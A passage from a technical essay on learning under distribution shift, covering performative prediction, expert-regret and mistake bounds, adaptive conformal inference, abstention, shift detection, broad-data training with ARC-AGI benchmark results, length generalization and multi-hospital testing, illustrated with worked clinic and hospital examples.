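Sometimes the distribution changes because people react to the model's predictions, which is called performative prediction. Suppose a hospital publishes an expected waiting time for its emergency department, and a long wait keeps some patients away. If it publishes θ minutes, the real average wait is 100 − 0.5θ minutes. The hospital starts by publishing 100, then repeatedly updates its forecast to the last wait it observed. The observed waits are 50, 75, 62.5 and so on, settling at about 67, the only forecast that equals the wait it produces.

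If patients react more strongly, so that the wait is 100 − 1.5θ, or zero if that is negative, a forecast of 40 would still come true. But if the hospital publishes 50 and then keeps updating its forecast to the latest wait, the waits will be 25, 62.5, about 6, then about 91, and will end up alternating between 0 and 100. Each forecast matches the latest data but is wrong once patients react to it.

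The difference is whether a change in the published forecast causes a smaller or a larger change in the next one. The same holds for models with many parameters. Suppose that

- changing the parameters by one unit moves the data by at most ε on average,
- moving a case by one unit changes the slope of its loss by at most β,
- the loss curves upwards by at least γ in every direction.

A change of one unit in the deployed model then changes the retrained model by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is below 1 and each round of retraining uses enough data to ignore sampling error, every round brings the model closer to a single fixed point, wherever it started. For the squared error in the hospital example, β/γ is 1, and ε is 0.5 in the first case and 1.5 in the second. Retraining more often doesn't help in the second case. The hospital would instead have to move its forecast only part of the way towards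 each new figure.

The framework of De Silva and colleagues also allows predictions to affect later labels. But their worked example doesn't test this, because the chance that a label repeats doesn't depend on what the learner predicts.

Repeated retraining can settle on one model even when another would have a lower error. Suppose a bank charges more interest to borrowers it expects to default, and the higher payments cause defaults. If it predicts a default probability of θ for a group of borrowers, the true probability becomes 0.1 + 0.8θ. Retraining settles at θ = 0.5, where the prediction is correct, half the borrowers default and the mean squared error is 0.25. If the bank predicted 0 instead, 10% would default and the mean squared error would be 0.10. Retraining would move the bank away from 0, because 0.1 fits the resulting data better.

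## Guarantees that hold under any change, and what they leave out

Some methods come with proofs that hold for every sequence of data, including one that an opponent designs to make the method fail. These proofs are consistent with the claim that no method can succeed under every shift. The argument for that claim concerned a learner that must answer every case, with a risk close to the best rule's, before it has any target labels. The methods with proofs relax at least one of those requirements or keep an assumption about the labels.

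### Regret against a set of experts

Suppose a hospital has N forecasters, which may be models, rules of thumb or doctors. Every day each forecaster answers the same yes-or-no question, the hospital gives its own answer, and everyone learns the correct answer by evening. In *How to Use Expert Advice*, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1997) analyse this problem without assuming anything about how the correct answers are generated. They compare the hospital's expected number of mistakes with the number made by the best forecaster over the whole period. The difference is called the regret, measured here against the best single forecaster rather than the best one on each day.

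A standard method gives every expert a weight of 1 and multiplies the weight by e^(−η) after each mistake. Each day, the learner picks an expert at random, in proportion to the weights, and follows it. If the learner errs with probability p on some day, the total weight that evening is at most e^(−ηp + η²/8) times what it was in the morning. Let L be the learner's expected number of mistakes over T days and L* the best expert's number. The final total is then at most N·e^(−ηL + Tη²/8). It is also at least e^(−ηL*), the best expert's own weight, so

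L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + Tη/8.

Setting η = √(8 ln N/T) makes the right-hand side equal to √(T ln N/2), a textbook bound that *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates. With 100 experts and 10,000 days, each mistake reduces an expert's weight by about 6%, and the learner's expected number of mistakes is at most about 152 more than the best expert's.

The bound does not limit how many mistakes the best expert makes. Suppose the right answer alternates between 1 and 0 for 10,000 days, and the only experts are "always 1" and "always 0". Each is wrong on 5,000 days, so the bound on the learner's mistakes is about 5,059. If someone thinks to add an expert that matches the pattern, "1 on odd days, 0 on even days", the bound falls to about 74.

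The bound grows only with the logarithm of N, so the hospital can add many experts with only a modest increase in the bound. For example, it can treat as an expert each plan that follows one of the 100 experts up to some day and another one afterwards. There are about 99 million such plans, but including them only raises the bound from 152 to 303, and it protects against one abrupt change at an unknown date. If plans may switch experts every day, however, there are 100^10,000 of them, and the bound is about 15,000 mistakes in 10,000 days, which guarantees nothing. The hospital therefore has to decide how often the best expert is likely to change, which is the kind of assumption that the previous section examined.

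### Mistake bounds

Nick Littlestone proved in 1988 that, for some classes of rules, a learner can keep its total number of mistakes within a fixed limit, whatever order the inputs come in. The guarantee requires that a single rule in the hypothesis class H label every input correctly.

The Littlestone dimension of H can be described using a questionnaire in which each question is an input and the next question depends on the answers so far. The dimension is the length of the longest such questionnaire for which every possible string of answers fits some rule in H. According to Littlestone's theorem, as Yang and colleagues restate it, a class has a mistake bound that holds for all its rules and all orders of inputs if and only if this dimension is finite, and the best possible bound equals the dimension.

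Requiring success in every order makes some simple kinds of rules impossible to learn with a bounded number of mistakes. Rules that put a single cut-off on a number between 0 and 1 have a VC dimension of 1, so they are easy to learn from independent draws. But their Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an opponent can keep asking about the middle of the range where the cut-off may still lie and call each of the learner's answers wrong.

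The class of rules that are positive at exactly one point has a Littlestone dimension of 1. As with the nearly identical class described earlier, a learner that predicts 0 until corrected makes at most one mistake, yet no fixed amount of data identifies the rule. The bound limits how many mistakes the learner makes but not when it makes them.

The number of mistakes also stays at one only because somebody corrects the learner after the first. Suppose the positive point is a rare combination of symptoms, and a hospital freezes the model after a million patients without it. If an outbreak then brings in patients with that combination, the frozen model is wrong about all of them.

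### Adaptive conformal inference

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to produce a set of answers meant to include the right one 90% of the time. It works with any model. Suppose a hospital forecasts tomorrow's admissions. It checks how far off its earlier forecasts were and reports a range around the new forecast just wide enough to have covered 90% of those errors. If all days are draws from the same distribution and there are enough past errors, the range contains the true number with about 90% probability, but this may not hold after a shift.

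Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keep the target miss rate α but build each range with a working rate α_t, which they adjust after every round:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here err_t is 1 if the range missed the truth and 0 if it did not, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which widens the next range, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. If α_t falls below 0, the range becomes infinite and cannot miss. If it rises above 1, the range becomes empty and cannot hit. So α_t always stays between −γ and 1 + γ, and adding up the updates gives

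|average of err_t − α| ≤ (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ)/(γT)

for every sequence of data. Starting from α_1 = 0.1, the right-hand side is 181/T. After 1,000 days the overall miss rate may still be as high as 28%, but after 10,000 days it must lie between 8.2% and 11.8%.

The proof does not depend on the quality of the forecasts, and a schedule that ignores the data satisfies the same bound. For example, the hospital could report on nine days out of every ten that admissions could be any number, and report an empty range on the tenth. It would miss exactly once every ten days, and its average miss rate over T days would never be further than 0.9/T from the target. Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues (2023) use a similar example in *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* to show that coverage alone is not enough. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio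 Algorithms* (2026) includes such a method among its baselines as the "Trivial Predictor".

The real method is far more useful than that schedule. Gibbs and Candès forecast the volatility of twelve stocks, and the adaptive ranges kept their coverage near 90% over two-year windows. Ranges with a fixed α clearly failed on some of the stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. But when Gibbs and Candès measured forecast errors in absolute instead of relative terms, the coverage of the adaptive ranges varied much more. The long-run guarantee is the same for both measures, so it doesn't explain this difference.

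The guarantee is also weak for any particular day. Starting from a working rate of 0.1, the method can miss 23 days in a row before its range becomes infinite, and those days could all fall during an epidemic. To bound the miss rate in a single round, Gibbs and Candès add assumptions, including a model of how the environment changes. Their bound depends on how fast the ideal working rate moves. Even in the most favourable case, with an average movement of 0.0001 per round and the best step size, it allows a typical gap of about 12 percentage points between a round's true miss rate and the target.

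Later work guarantees more than average coverage. Bhatnagar and colleagues also bound the regret under a loss of 0.9 for each unit by which a range is too narrow and 0.1 for each unit by which it is too wide. The useless schedule does not meet this bound. The bound covers every interval of time, because a learner can have low regret over a whole year and still do badly in the weeks after a change. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) gives a method whose coverage holds within each group that the user specifies, such as an age band. These guarantees still apply to averages over many rounds.

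Holding the average so close to its target makes some ranges worse when nothing has shifted. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) explain in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that the number of misses varies by chance even when every range has a miss probability of exactly 10%. Over a million independent rounds, its standard deviation is 300. The bound above allows the count to be off by only 181, so perfect ranges would break it more often than not, and a method that obeys it has to make some good ranges worse to keep the count within the bound. Gui and colleagues prove that a long-run guarantee need not worsen the rate of error on unshifted data if its permitted deviation shrinks no faster than 1/√T, but that any guarantee that tightens faster does worsen it.

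The update also requires the true outcome after every round. If the hospital learns the outcome on only some days, it can control the miss rate on those days. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) notes that misses on the other days "leave no trace in the observed data", and it needs a further assumption to extend its guarantee to them.

### Declining to answer

A learner that can abstain doesn't need target labels, but it leaves some cases unanswered. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) introduced the setting in which the learner sees unlabelled target inputs and may decline to label any of them. Kalai and Kanade's algorithm, described earlier, uses this setting.

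Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, first fits a rule h to the source. It then searches the hypothesis class for another rule that agrees with h on every source case but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the target inputs. If it finds one, the source cases give no way to tell which rule is right, so the algorithm declines to classify all inputs on which they disagree and searches again. Each successful search removes more than a share ε of the target sample, so there are fewer than 1/ε of them.

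When the search finds nothing more, the remaining inputs that h gets wrong make up at most a share ε of the target sample. The true rule is in the class and agrees with h on the source, so if the two disagreed on more of the remaining inputs, the search would have found it. For a class of VC dimension 10, with a million source cases and a million target inputs, the theorem guarantees with 95% confidence that the target error is at most about 7% and that the method declines at most about 3.4% of source cases. Both bounds shrink in proportion to √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors, where d is the VC dimension and n is the size of each sample. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method can improve on √(d/n) for every class.

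This works even if an opponent chooses the target inputs after studying h. The opponent could find one image that h gets wrong and send it a thousand times. A method can guard against that only if it looks at the target inputs when deciding what to decline. Kalai and Kanade note that the unlabelled inputs and the option to decline are both provably necessary for this kind of guarantee.

As with Kalai and Kanade's algorithm, the learner may decline to make predictions for a far larger share of target examples than of source examples. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that these refusals can disproportionately affect people whom the training data left out. In such cases, they recommend collecting more diverse data or sometimes not using machine learning at all.

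The labelling rule must also stay the same. Goldwasser and colleagues state this assumption and give illegal images as an example where it is plausible, because US law defines them by the image alone. If the law changes, the guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee also weakens when no rule in the class fits the labels perfectly. If the best rule is wrong on a share η of both source and target, no learner can guarantee that errors and refusals together stay below the order of √η, which is of the order of 10% for η = 1%.

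### Detecting a shift

A more modest aim is to detect a change and alert someone. A two-sample test compares a sample of source inputs with a sample of target inputs and raises an alarm if they differ by more than chance would explain. For images, the test can use a classifier that distinguishes source from target inputs, like the one used earlier to estimate the distance between them. If the classifier is right on clearly more than half of an equal mix of held-back inputs, the distributions differ. The test needs no assumption about the type of shift, only that each sample consists of independent draws.

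In the clinic example, this means comparing the shares of positive tests. If the share is 27% at the first clinic and 41% at the second, 200 patients from each are enough to detect the difference about five times out of six. With a million from each, the comparison would also flag a rise from 27% to 27.3%, which might not affect anybody's treatment. The comparison can show that the inputs changed, but not whether the model has become worse.

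The opposite failure is more serious. If the labels change but the distribution of inputs does not, the two-sample test raises an alarm only as often as it would if nothing had changed. At the usual threshold that is 5% of the time, however much data there is. No test on unlabelled inputs alone can therefore detect a pure concept shift, but a few labels can reveal one. If every label at the clinic has flipped, the patient's test result disagrees with the diagnosis in 81% of cases instead of 19%. With 11 diagnoses, concluding that the labels have flipped when most disagree with the test results, and that they haven't otherwise, is wrong less than 1% of the time.

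Out-of-distribution detection tries to flag single inputs that do not come from the source distribution. Suppose a lab flags any reading outside the range of its past readings. If it has 999 past readings, and they and the next one are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, the chance of a false alarm is 2 in 1,000, whatever that distribution is. There can be no such guarantee that the rule will catch inputs from a different distribution. For example, a broken machine that always shows the same normal value will never set off an alarm.

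Theorems on when detection is learnable reflect this asymmetry. The learner trains only on familiar inputs, and the unfamiliar ones may be concentrated wherever its detector is weakest. In one setting, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) finds that detection is learnable only if the learner's class of rules contains every possible rule, except perhaps the one that calls all inputs unfamiliar. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, describe the existing theory as highly pessimistic, although detection works reasonably well in practice. They show that several negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability, where the amount of data needed may depend on the problem. A lab in that position can know that some number of readings would be enough, but not whether it has collected that many.

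### The flipped clinic with and without diagnoses

In the earlier example, either nothing had changed at the second clinic or every label had flipped. No learner without diagnoses from that clinic could guarantee a risk below 0.5, which is 5,000 expected mistakes on 10,000 patients.

If a diagnosis arrives after each prediction, the learner can treat the clinic's four rules as experts. In either version, one of the rules is expected to make about 1,000 mistakes. The regret bound for four experts is 83, so the learner's expected number of mistakes is at most about 1,083, even if it doesn't know which version is true. Adaptive conformal inference would also reach its 90% coverage target in both versions, but if the labels have flipped and it still uses the old model's scores, it would do so mainly by predicting "ill or healthy".

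Methods that work without diagnoses don't help here, because the inputs look the same as at the first clinic. An abstaining learner has no new reason to decline to classify anyone, and a two-sample test has no difference to detect. A clinic that relied on these methods would keep calling every patient healthy while 90% of them were ill. The guarantee for abstention excludes this case by assuming a fixed labelling rule, and the two-sample test only covers changes in the inputs.

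## Whether training on very broad data removes the need for assumptions

The learner that failed at the flipped clinic had data from only one other clinic. Suppose it had instead trained on records from 10,000 clinics, medical textbooks, and much of the public internet. Some of those clinics probably code "healthy" as 1, so the learner would already have seen reversed labels. Developers train today's large models in roughly this way. Broad data leave fewer inputs with zero probability in the source and allow a model to adapt to a new task from a few examples, without retraining.

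### Tasks designed to be new

Games that no model has seen before are a demanding test of this. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a collection of small puzzle games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, has a handful of possible actions, and receives no instructions, so it has to work out even the aim of the game by playing. Each game has at least six levels. The designers avoided language, numbers and resemblance to existing video games. They also compared the games with each other, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

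People can solve all of the games. When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best score of any leading AI system was 0.50%, according to the paper's April revision. The next models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18% (ARC Prize, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*). Scores then rose quickly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% on 24 July (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

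The 62.7% comes from the foundation's Standard harness, the program that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves. It treats all models alike and carries forward only the notes that a model saves. On a different harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, Astra scored 99.9%. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that the same two settings had a large effect on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. At least some of the low scores therefore came from models losing track of earlier reasoning, and anyone comparing scores from different harnesses would mistake better memory for a better response to novelty.

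The score depends on whether a player finishes and how many actions it needs. Every action yields an observation of the new game, so the number of actions measures how much data from the target the player used. On the second harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

This is consistent with the impossibility argument, because the player gets information from the target with every move. But it counts against a practical conclusion people might draw from the argument, that a trained model will be helpless on tasks unlike any in its training data.

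### What dense coverage can do

The foundation's experience with its two earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, makes it hard to tell how much such tasks differ from the training data. In both benchmarks, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, and the foundation kept the scoring tasks private, so a model could not simply memorise the answers.

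*ARC-AGI-3* explains how a developer can get around this. A model invents similar tasks and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, the training tasks are so close together that a private task drawn from the same distribution will closely resemble some of them, leaving the model little to adapt to. The foundation believes that something like this has happened to both benchmarks, intentionally or not. Part of its evidence is a reasoning trace in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta, although the prompt represented colours by numbers without mentioning ARC or explaining the code.

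The trace is good evidence that ARC tasks were in the training data, but it doesn't show how much of the model's score depended on them. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2. Either better reasoning or denser coverage of similar tasks in the training data could alone have produced those scores.

The same doubt applies to ARC-AGI-3. A developer who has the public demonstration games could presumably generate thousands more in the same format. ARC Prize observed Astra building a compact model of each game's rules in its notes, tracking objects and planning sequences of moves. This looks like adaptation during play, but Astra could also have learned to take such notes by practicing on many similar games. The earlier failures are less ambiguous. The Decoder reported that Opus 4.6, with a hand-built harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders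 knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one, so the strategies they built for the first game did not transfer to the second.

The benchmark also limits what can be new. Its designers restricted the games to what they call core knowledge: objects persist and collide, shapes can rotate or enclose each other, things fall or bounce, and some objects pursue goals. They made later levels harder by combining ideas from earlier ones. A game may therefore be unlike any other game even though it contains only familiar elements. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games are deterministic, have a fixed format and closed-ended goals, and do not represent the complexity of the real world.

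### Adapting from examples in the prompt

A model can change its predictions in response to examples in its prompt while its parameters stay the same. A simplified calculation shows how this ability depends on the training mixture.

Suppose each training sequence consists of labelled cases from one task θ, and the tasks differ only in how they label inputs. The network learns to predict each label from the cases before it. Let π(θ) be the share of training sequences that come from task θ. If the loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct label, the best possible predictor is

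P(y | x, examples) = Σ_θ w(θ)·P(y | x, θ),

where the weight w(θ) is proportional to π(θ) times the probability that task θ gives to the labels in the prompt. In other words, the predictor averages over the training tasks, and tasks that explain the examples well count for more.

In the clinic example, suppose one training clinic in 1,000 has flipped labels and all the others resemble the first clinic. Under flipped labels, 72 of every 73 patients who test negative are labelled "ill", compared with 1 in 73 elsewhere. Each patient in the prompt who tests negative and is labelled "ill" therefore multiplies the odds that the labels are flipped by 72. The odds start at 1 to 999 and rise to about 5 to 1 after two such patients and 374 to 1 after three. If only one training clinic in a million had flipped labels, four such patients would bring the odds to about 27 to 1.

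The best argument I can construct for broad data is that making a task a thousand times rarer in training raises the number of examples needed by fewer than two, so the mixture can include an enormous variety of tasks without requiring many more examples for each. But if no training clinic has flipped labels, π(θ) is zero for that task, and its weight stays at zero whatever the prompt contains. The predictor would still call patients with negative tests healthy after a thousand corrections.

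Real networks only approximate this predictor, and the formula doesn't determine what they do on a task missing from the mixture. A network trained on data from hospitals that reversed their codes for sex and for smoking might also handle a reversed code for illness well. It would succeed because the new task resembles the training tasks in a way the network has learned, and whether the tasks share that resemblance depends on the two distributions.

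The examples in the prompt are also labelled cases from the target, the same kind of evidence that let the learner with four experts handle the flipped clinic. A sentence such as "this hospital codes healthy as 1" can replace them, but then somebody has to know how the target differs from the source. The prompt is a convenient place to state that structural assumption.

Agents that learn from a record of their own actions also have to cope with stale entries, and different changes make different entries stale. If two buttons on a machine swap functions, the agent's notes about the buttons become wrong, but its notes about where things are remain correct. If its goal changes, the notes about the buttons remain correct, but the record of which actions earned a reward can mislead it. Run and Ding want evaluations to change conditions during the run, vary how often the changes happen and how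 visible they are, and measure how quickly the agent recovers.

### Facts that change with time

Even broad data contain no record of what happens after they are collected. Suppose a language model's training text ends in June, and in December somebody asks it who leads a certain country. The text is the same whether the government falls in October or survives, so no amount of text from before June would settle the answer.

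Text about many countries can still help, because it shows how often leaders change. If leaders stay for four years on average and leave at a constant rate, there is about a 12% chance that the June answer is out of date by December and a 39% chance after two years. These figures could be used to set a model's confidence in the June answer. The calculation assumes that the past rate of change will continue, which is the kind of assumption learners needed in the earlier section on slow or predictable change.

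More text can even favour the wrong answer. If a new leader took office in May, most documents that name a leader will name the predecessor, so a model that follows the majority would be wrong about who was leader even in June. The model has to take a document's date into account for this question, but for others, such as the boiling point of water, it should mostly ignore the date.

The usual remedy is to put a recent document into the prompt, which works if the document is still correct. But if a search returns last year's page, the model gets a clear and relevant but outdated answer, and the problem of stale context recurs.

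### From short inputs to longer ones

Input length is a useful test of what coverage can guarantee, because we can easily specify which inputs the training data contain. A model trained on five-digit additions may get all of them right and still fail on six-digit ones. Yang and colleagues say this often happens in practice, though the experiments they cite date from 2022 and 2024 and so are weak evidence about current models. When does correct behaviour on all short inputs guarantee correct behaviour on longer ones?

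For some classes of rules, the correct answers for all strings up to a known length determine the answers for all longer strings. One such class uses finite automata. A finite automaton is a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and outputs yes or no at the end. For example, a string can record the use of a light's button, with 1 for a press and 0 for a moment without one. If every press switches the light between off and on, a machine with two states can track whether the light is on at the end. Yang and colleagues report a bound that Thomas Chen, Tengyu Ma and Zhiyuan Li published in 2025, which shows that for rules that need at most q states, the known length is 2q − 2.

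The standard argument for such a bound combines the states of two automata, giving at most 2q states. Two states belong to the same group if every string of length up to k gives the same output from both. At k = 0 there are at most two groups, the states that output yes and those that output no. Each time k increases by one, either some group splits or all the groups stay the same, and once they stay the same, no later step can split them. There can be at most 2q groups, so the splitting ends after at most 2q − 2 steps. If the two starting states are still in the same group then, the automata agree on every string.

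For ten states, the required length is 18, and there are 524,286 strings of 0s and 1s up to that length. For 100 states, the length is 198 and the number of strings is about 8 × 10⁵⁹. Far fewer strings may be enough if they are chosen well, but the guarantee as stated assumes that the learner has every string up to the required length. It also requires a limit on q, because a learner with all the strings up to length 18 has no guarantee if the rule has 11 states.

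No such formula exists for some other classes, such as linear grammars. A grammar is a finite list of rules for building strings. In a linear grammar, each rule leaves at most one place where building can continue. For example, a rule can help build a palindrome by putting the same letter on both sides of that place. There are finitely many grammars of any given size, so checking strings up to some finite length is always enough to tell apart those that produce different strings. But no program can compute an upper limit on that length for every size. Such a program would let us decide whether any two linear grammars produce the same strings by comparing their strings up to the limit, and no algorithm can decide that in general.

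Some classes of transformers, the networks behind most language models, have a computable bound on the training length needed to generalize to longer inputs, and others do not. C-RASP is a small programming language whose programs researchers can convert into transformers. According to Yang and colleagues, the full language has no computable bound, while in a restricted version the required length grows exponentially with program size. For certain one-layer transformers, it grows at most with the square of the numerical precision. To rely on any of these results, a developer would have to know that the true rule belongs to the right class.

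### Why a result about length does not cover difficulty

Even a good bound for length doesn't transfer to other kinds of difficulty. In the earlier example, the light could follow one of two rules. Either each press switches the light to its other state, or the first press turns it on and later presses do nothing. Both rules need only two states, so all strings up to length 2 are enough to tell them apart. The string "press, press" distinguishes them because it leaves the light off under the first rule and on under the second.

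The data could also be ordered by the number of presses. A learner could have every sequence of length up to a million with at most one press, and the two rules would still agree on all of them. If we think of the presses as steps in a plan, the learner has seen many one-step plans but cannot determine what a second step does. Complete data on very short sequences would have been more useful than this huge collection of long ones.

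Yang and colleagues conclude from their no-free-lunch theorem for hierarchies that a transformer bound which holds for longer inputs does not automatically hold for harder theorems, deeper recursion or plans that reach further ahead. Testing a model on longer documents therefore does not test it on longer chains of reasoning.

Much of the training text for language models also differs from the labelled strings in these theorems, because it mostly shows acceptable sentences without a matching list of unacceptable ones. Yang and colleagues study a learner that sees only positive examples and must identify the complete set they come from. If every candidate set is infinite, some fixed number of examples always suffices exactly when there is a limit on how many elements two different sets can share. For example, two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so any two points on a line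 identify it, even though there are infinitely many lines. The set of whole numbers and the set of even numbers share infinitely many elements, and a learner that sees only even numbers can't tell which set they come from. Producing one new correct example is an easier goal than identifying the whole set, and may be closer to what people want from a language model.

### Is the worst case still relevant?

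There are two ways to interpret the success of broad training. It may replace a narrow assumption, such as a fixed P(Y|X), with the weaker assumption that the training data cover whatever matters in the target. Or the worst case may never have been a practical concern, because the targets people encounter are not the ones an adversary would choose.

The two readings give very different risks for the clinics. Suppose the model trained on the mixture with one flipped clinic in 1,000 is used at a new clinic, where no diagnoses are available. Its best rule is to call everybody healthy. The risk is 0.10 at an ordinary clinic and 0.90 at a flipped one, which averages 0.1008 if new clinics come from the same population as the training clinics. In the worst case, no learner can guarantee a risk below 0.5. Somebody who chooses models for thousands of ordinary clinics can reasonably care about the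 average. But the average depends on the i.i.d. assumption, applied to clinics, so there is no reason to expect a risk of 0.1008 at a clinic in a country whose records are not in the training data.

I find the coverage reading more convincing because it also explains the failures. On this reading, models should succeed on new combinations of familiar ingredients and struggle when the training data lack the cases that would settle the answer, as with the second press of the button or an election after the data end. Such gaps may be uncommon, as the other reading holds, and the rapid progress on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that people have often overestimated how much new tasks differ from old ones. But how common the gaps are is an empirical question, and the answer for puzzle games may not hold for hospitals.

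Coverage is also hard to check. Very rare cases may never appear in the training sample, even if they have nonzero probability in the source. Combinations of features are a bigger problem, because sixty yes-or-no features have more than 10¹⁸ combinations, and even ten trillion examples would include fewer than one in 100,000 of them. A model can handle the rest only if the features combine in the target as they do in the combinations it has seen.

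A statistician can at least check one hospital's records and see that they include no old patients, but it is hard to identify what is missing from data that covers a large part of the internet.

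## Why a held-out test proves less when the distribution changes

If nobody can list what a model's training data lack, the obvious alternative is to test the model on cases it has not seen. When the distribution stays the same, this works extremely well. Set aside n labelled cases, train on the rest, and count the finished model's errors on the held-out cases. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed error rate lies within

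√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

of the true risk with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points. It is the same for a four-line rule and for a network that nobody understands. Using the held-out cases to choose among 50 finished models widens the margin only to about 1.9 points.

The calculation requires the held-out cases to come from the same distribution as the cases the model will be used on. A test on patients held out at the source hospital estimates only the source risk.

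### Counting hospitals instead of patients

Suppose a team tests its model on 2,000 patients at each of five hospitals and wants to know the average risk over all the hospitals that might use it. That makes 10,000 patients again, but the patients of one hospital share its machines, its staff and its way of recording diagnoses. If the risk averages 10% and has a standard deviation of 5 points between hospitals, the variance of the team's estimate is

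0.05²/5 + 0.0875/10,000 ≈ 0.00051.

The first term comes from the choice of hospitals and the second from the choice of patients. The estimate is about as precise as one from 177 patients, each from a different, randomly chosen hospital. Testing unlimited patients at the same five hospitals would raise that number only to 180.

In practice the team doesn't know how much the risk varies between hospitals. Hoeffding's inequality still applies, with hospitals in place of patients, because each hospital's risk is between 0 and 1. The margin is about 61 points with five hospitals and about 14 with a hundred, and the team would need 10,000 hospitals to get back to 1.4 points.

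If all five hospitals had error rates near 10%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the usual formula for small samples would give a margin of about 6 points rather than 61. But that formula assumes that risks follow a bell curve, and five hospitals are too few to check this. If the model fails completely at one hospital in ten, a random sample of five will include no such hospital 59% of the time. Five successes out of five are compatible, at 95% confidence, with failure at up to 45% of hospitals. To lower that limit to 5%, the team needs 59 successes in a row.

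### A distribution over environments

Even these margins depend on the assumption that the hospitals were drawn at random from the population that matters. Formally, that population is a distribution over environments, also called a meta-distribution. An environment is drawn from it first, and cases are then drawn from that environment's own distribution. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) gives the example of medical imaging, where the meta-distribution might cover candidate hospitals or possible changes to one hospital's setup.

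Under this assumption, much of ordinary learning theory still applies. In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) ask how many environments a learner must see before its rule has a risk of at most τ in all but a share γ of environments. This goal is stricter than a low average error. They point out that an average error of 25% could mean no errors in three quarters of the environments and only errors in the rest.

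The only assumption about how the environments are related is that some rule in the hypothesis class has a risk of at most τ − α in all of them. The learner picks the rule whose worst risk over the observed environments is smallest. The number of environments it needs depends on the size of the largest set of environments in which the rules can produce every pattern of success (a risk below τ − α) and failure (a risk above τ). This size is at most of order d·log(1/α), where d is the VC dimension, so any class that is learnable from ordinary samples is also learnable here.

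Suppose the learner can measure the risk of each of the clinic's four rules exactly at every clinic it visits. A rule that fails at more than a tenth of all clinics passes at k random ones with probability below 0.9^k. For k = 42, the chance that any such rule among the four passes at every clinic visited is below 5%. But there must also be a rule that passes everywhere. If the population includes both ordinary clinics and clinics with flipped labels, no rule has a risk below 0.5 at both.

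*Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (Duchi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) presents methods for putting ranges around a model's predictions in a new environment. One method fits the model at some hospitals, then finds how wide the ranges must be at each of the others to cover 90% of that hospital's patients. Suppose there are five of the other hospitals, and the user adopts the largest of their five widths. If the next hospital is exchangeable with them, meaning every ordering of the six is equally likely, the probability that it needs a larger width than all five is at most 1/6. The user can therefore be at least 83% confident that the ranges will cover 90% of its patients. Raising that confidence to 90% requires nine such hospitals, and 95% requires nineteen.

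The 83% confidence applies to a hospital drawn at random, so it gives little assurance about a hospital known to be unusual. Duchi and colleagues show that no method can guarantee coverage for each particular environment without further assumptions, although approximate guarantees are possible.

The assumption of random draws is often false. Hospitals that take part in studies tend to have research staff and good electronic records, so a rural clinic may have had no chance of selection. If five hospitals in one chain share a laboratory and a records system, they provide little more information than one hospital would. The population can also change between the study and the model's use. *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching* (2019) goes further and considers an estimate of the risk over the meta-distribution uninformative for any practical number of source environments,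 because the learner has no information about the possible targets during training.

### Only one future

A team with enough money could test a model at a hundred hospitals, but it can't test the model on a hundred possible versions of next year. The usual substitute is a backtest, in which the team trains the model on data up to the end of some past year, tests it on the following year, and repeats this for every year on record.

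Ten such tests would give a margin of 43 points if they were independent, but they are not, because consecutive tests share most of their training data and a slow change can affect several of them. In the stock-market study described earlier, eight years of daily prices counted as roughly eight independent observations.

Trusting a backtest also means assuming that future changes will resemble past ones. If each year has a 5% chance of bringing some new kind of change that ruins the model, there is about a 60% chance that ten years of records contain no such change. The team also knows how the past turned out. Someone who backtests a model on 2020 knows that a pandemic arrived and may have picked inputs that remained useful through it, so hindsight can improve the result even though the model never trained on data from that year.

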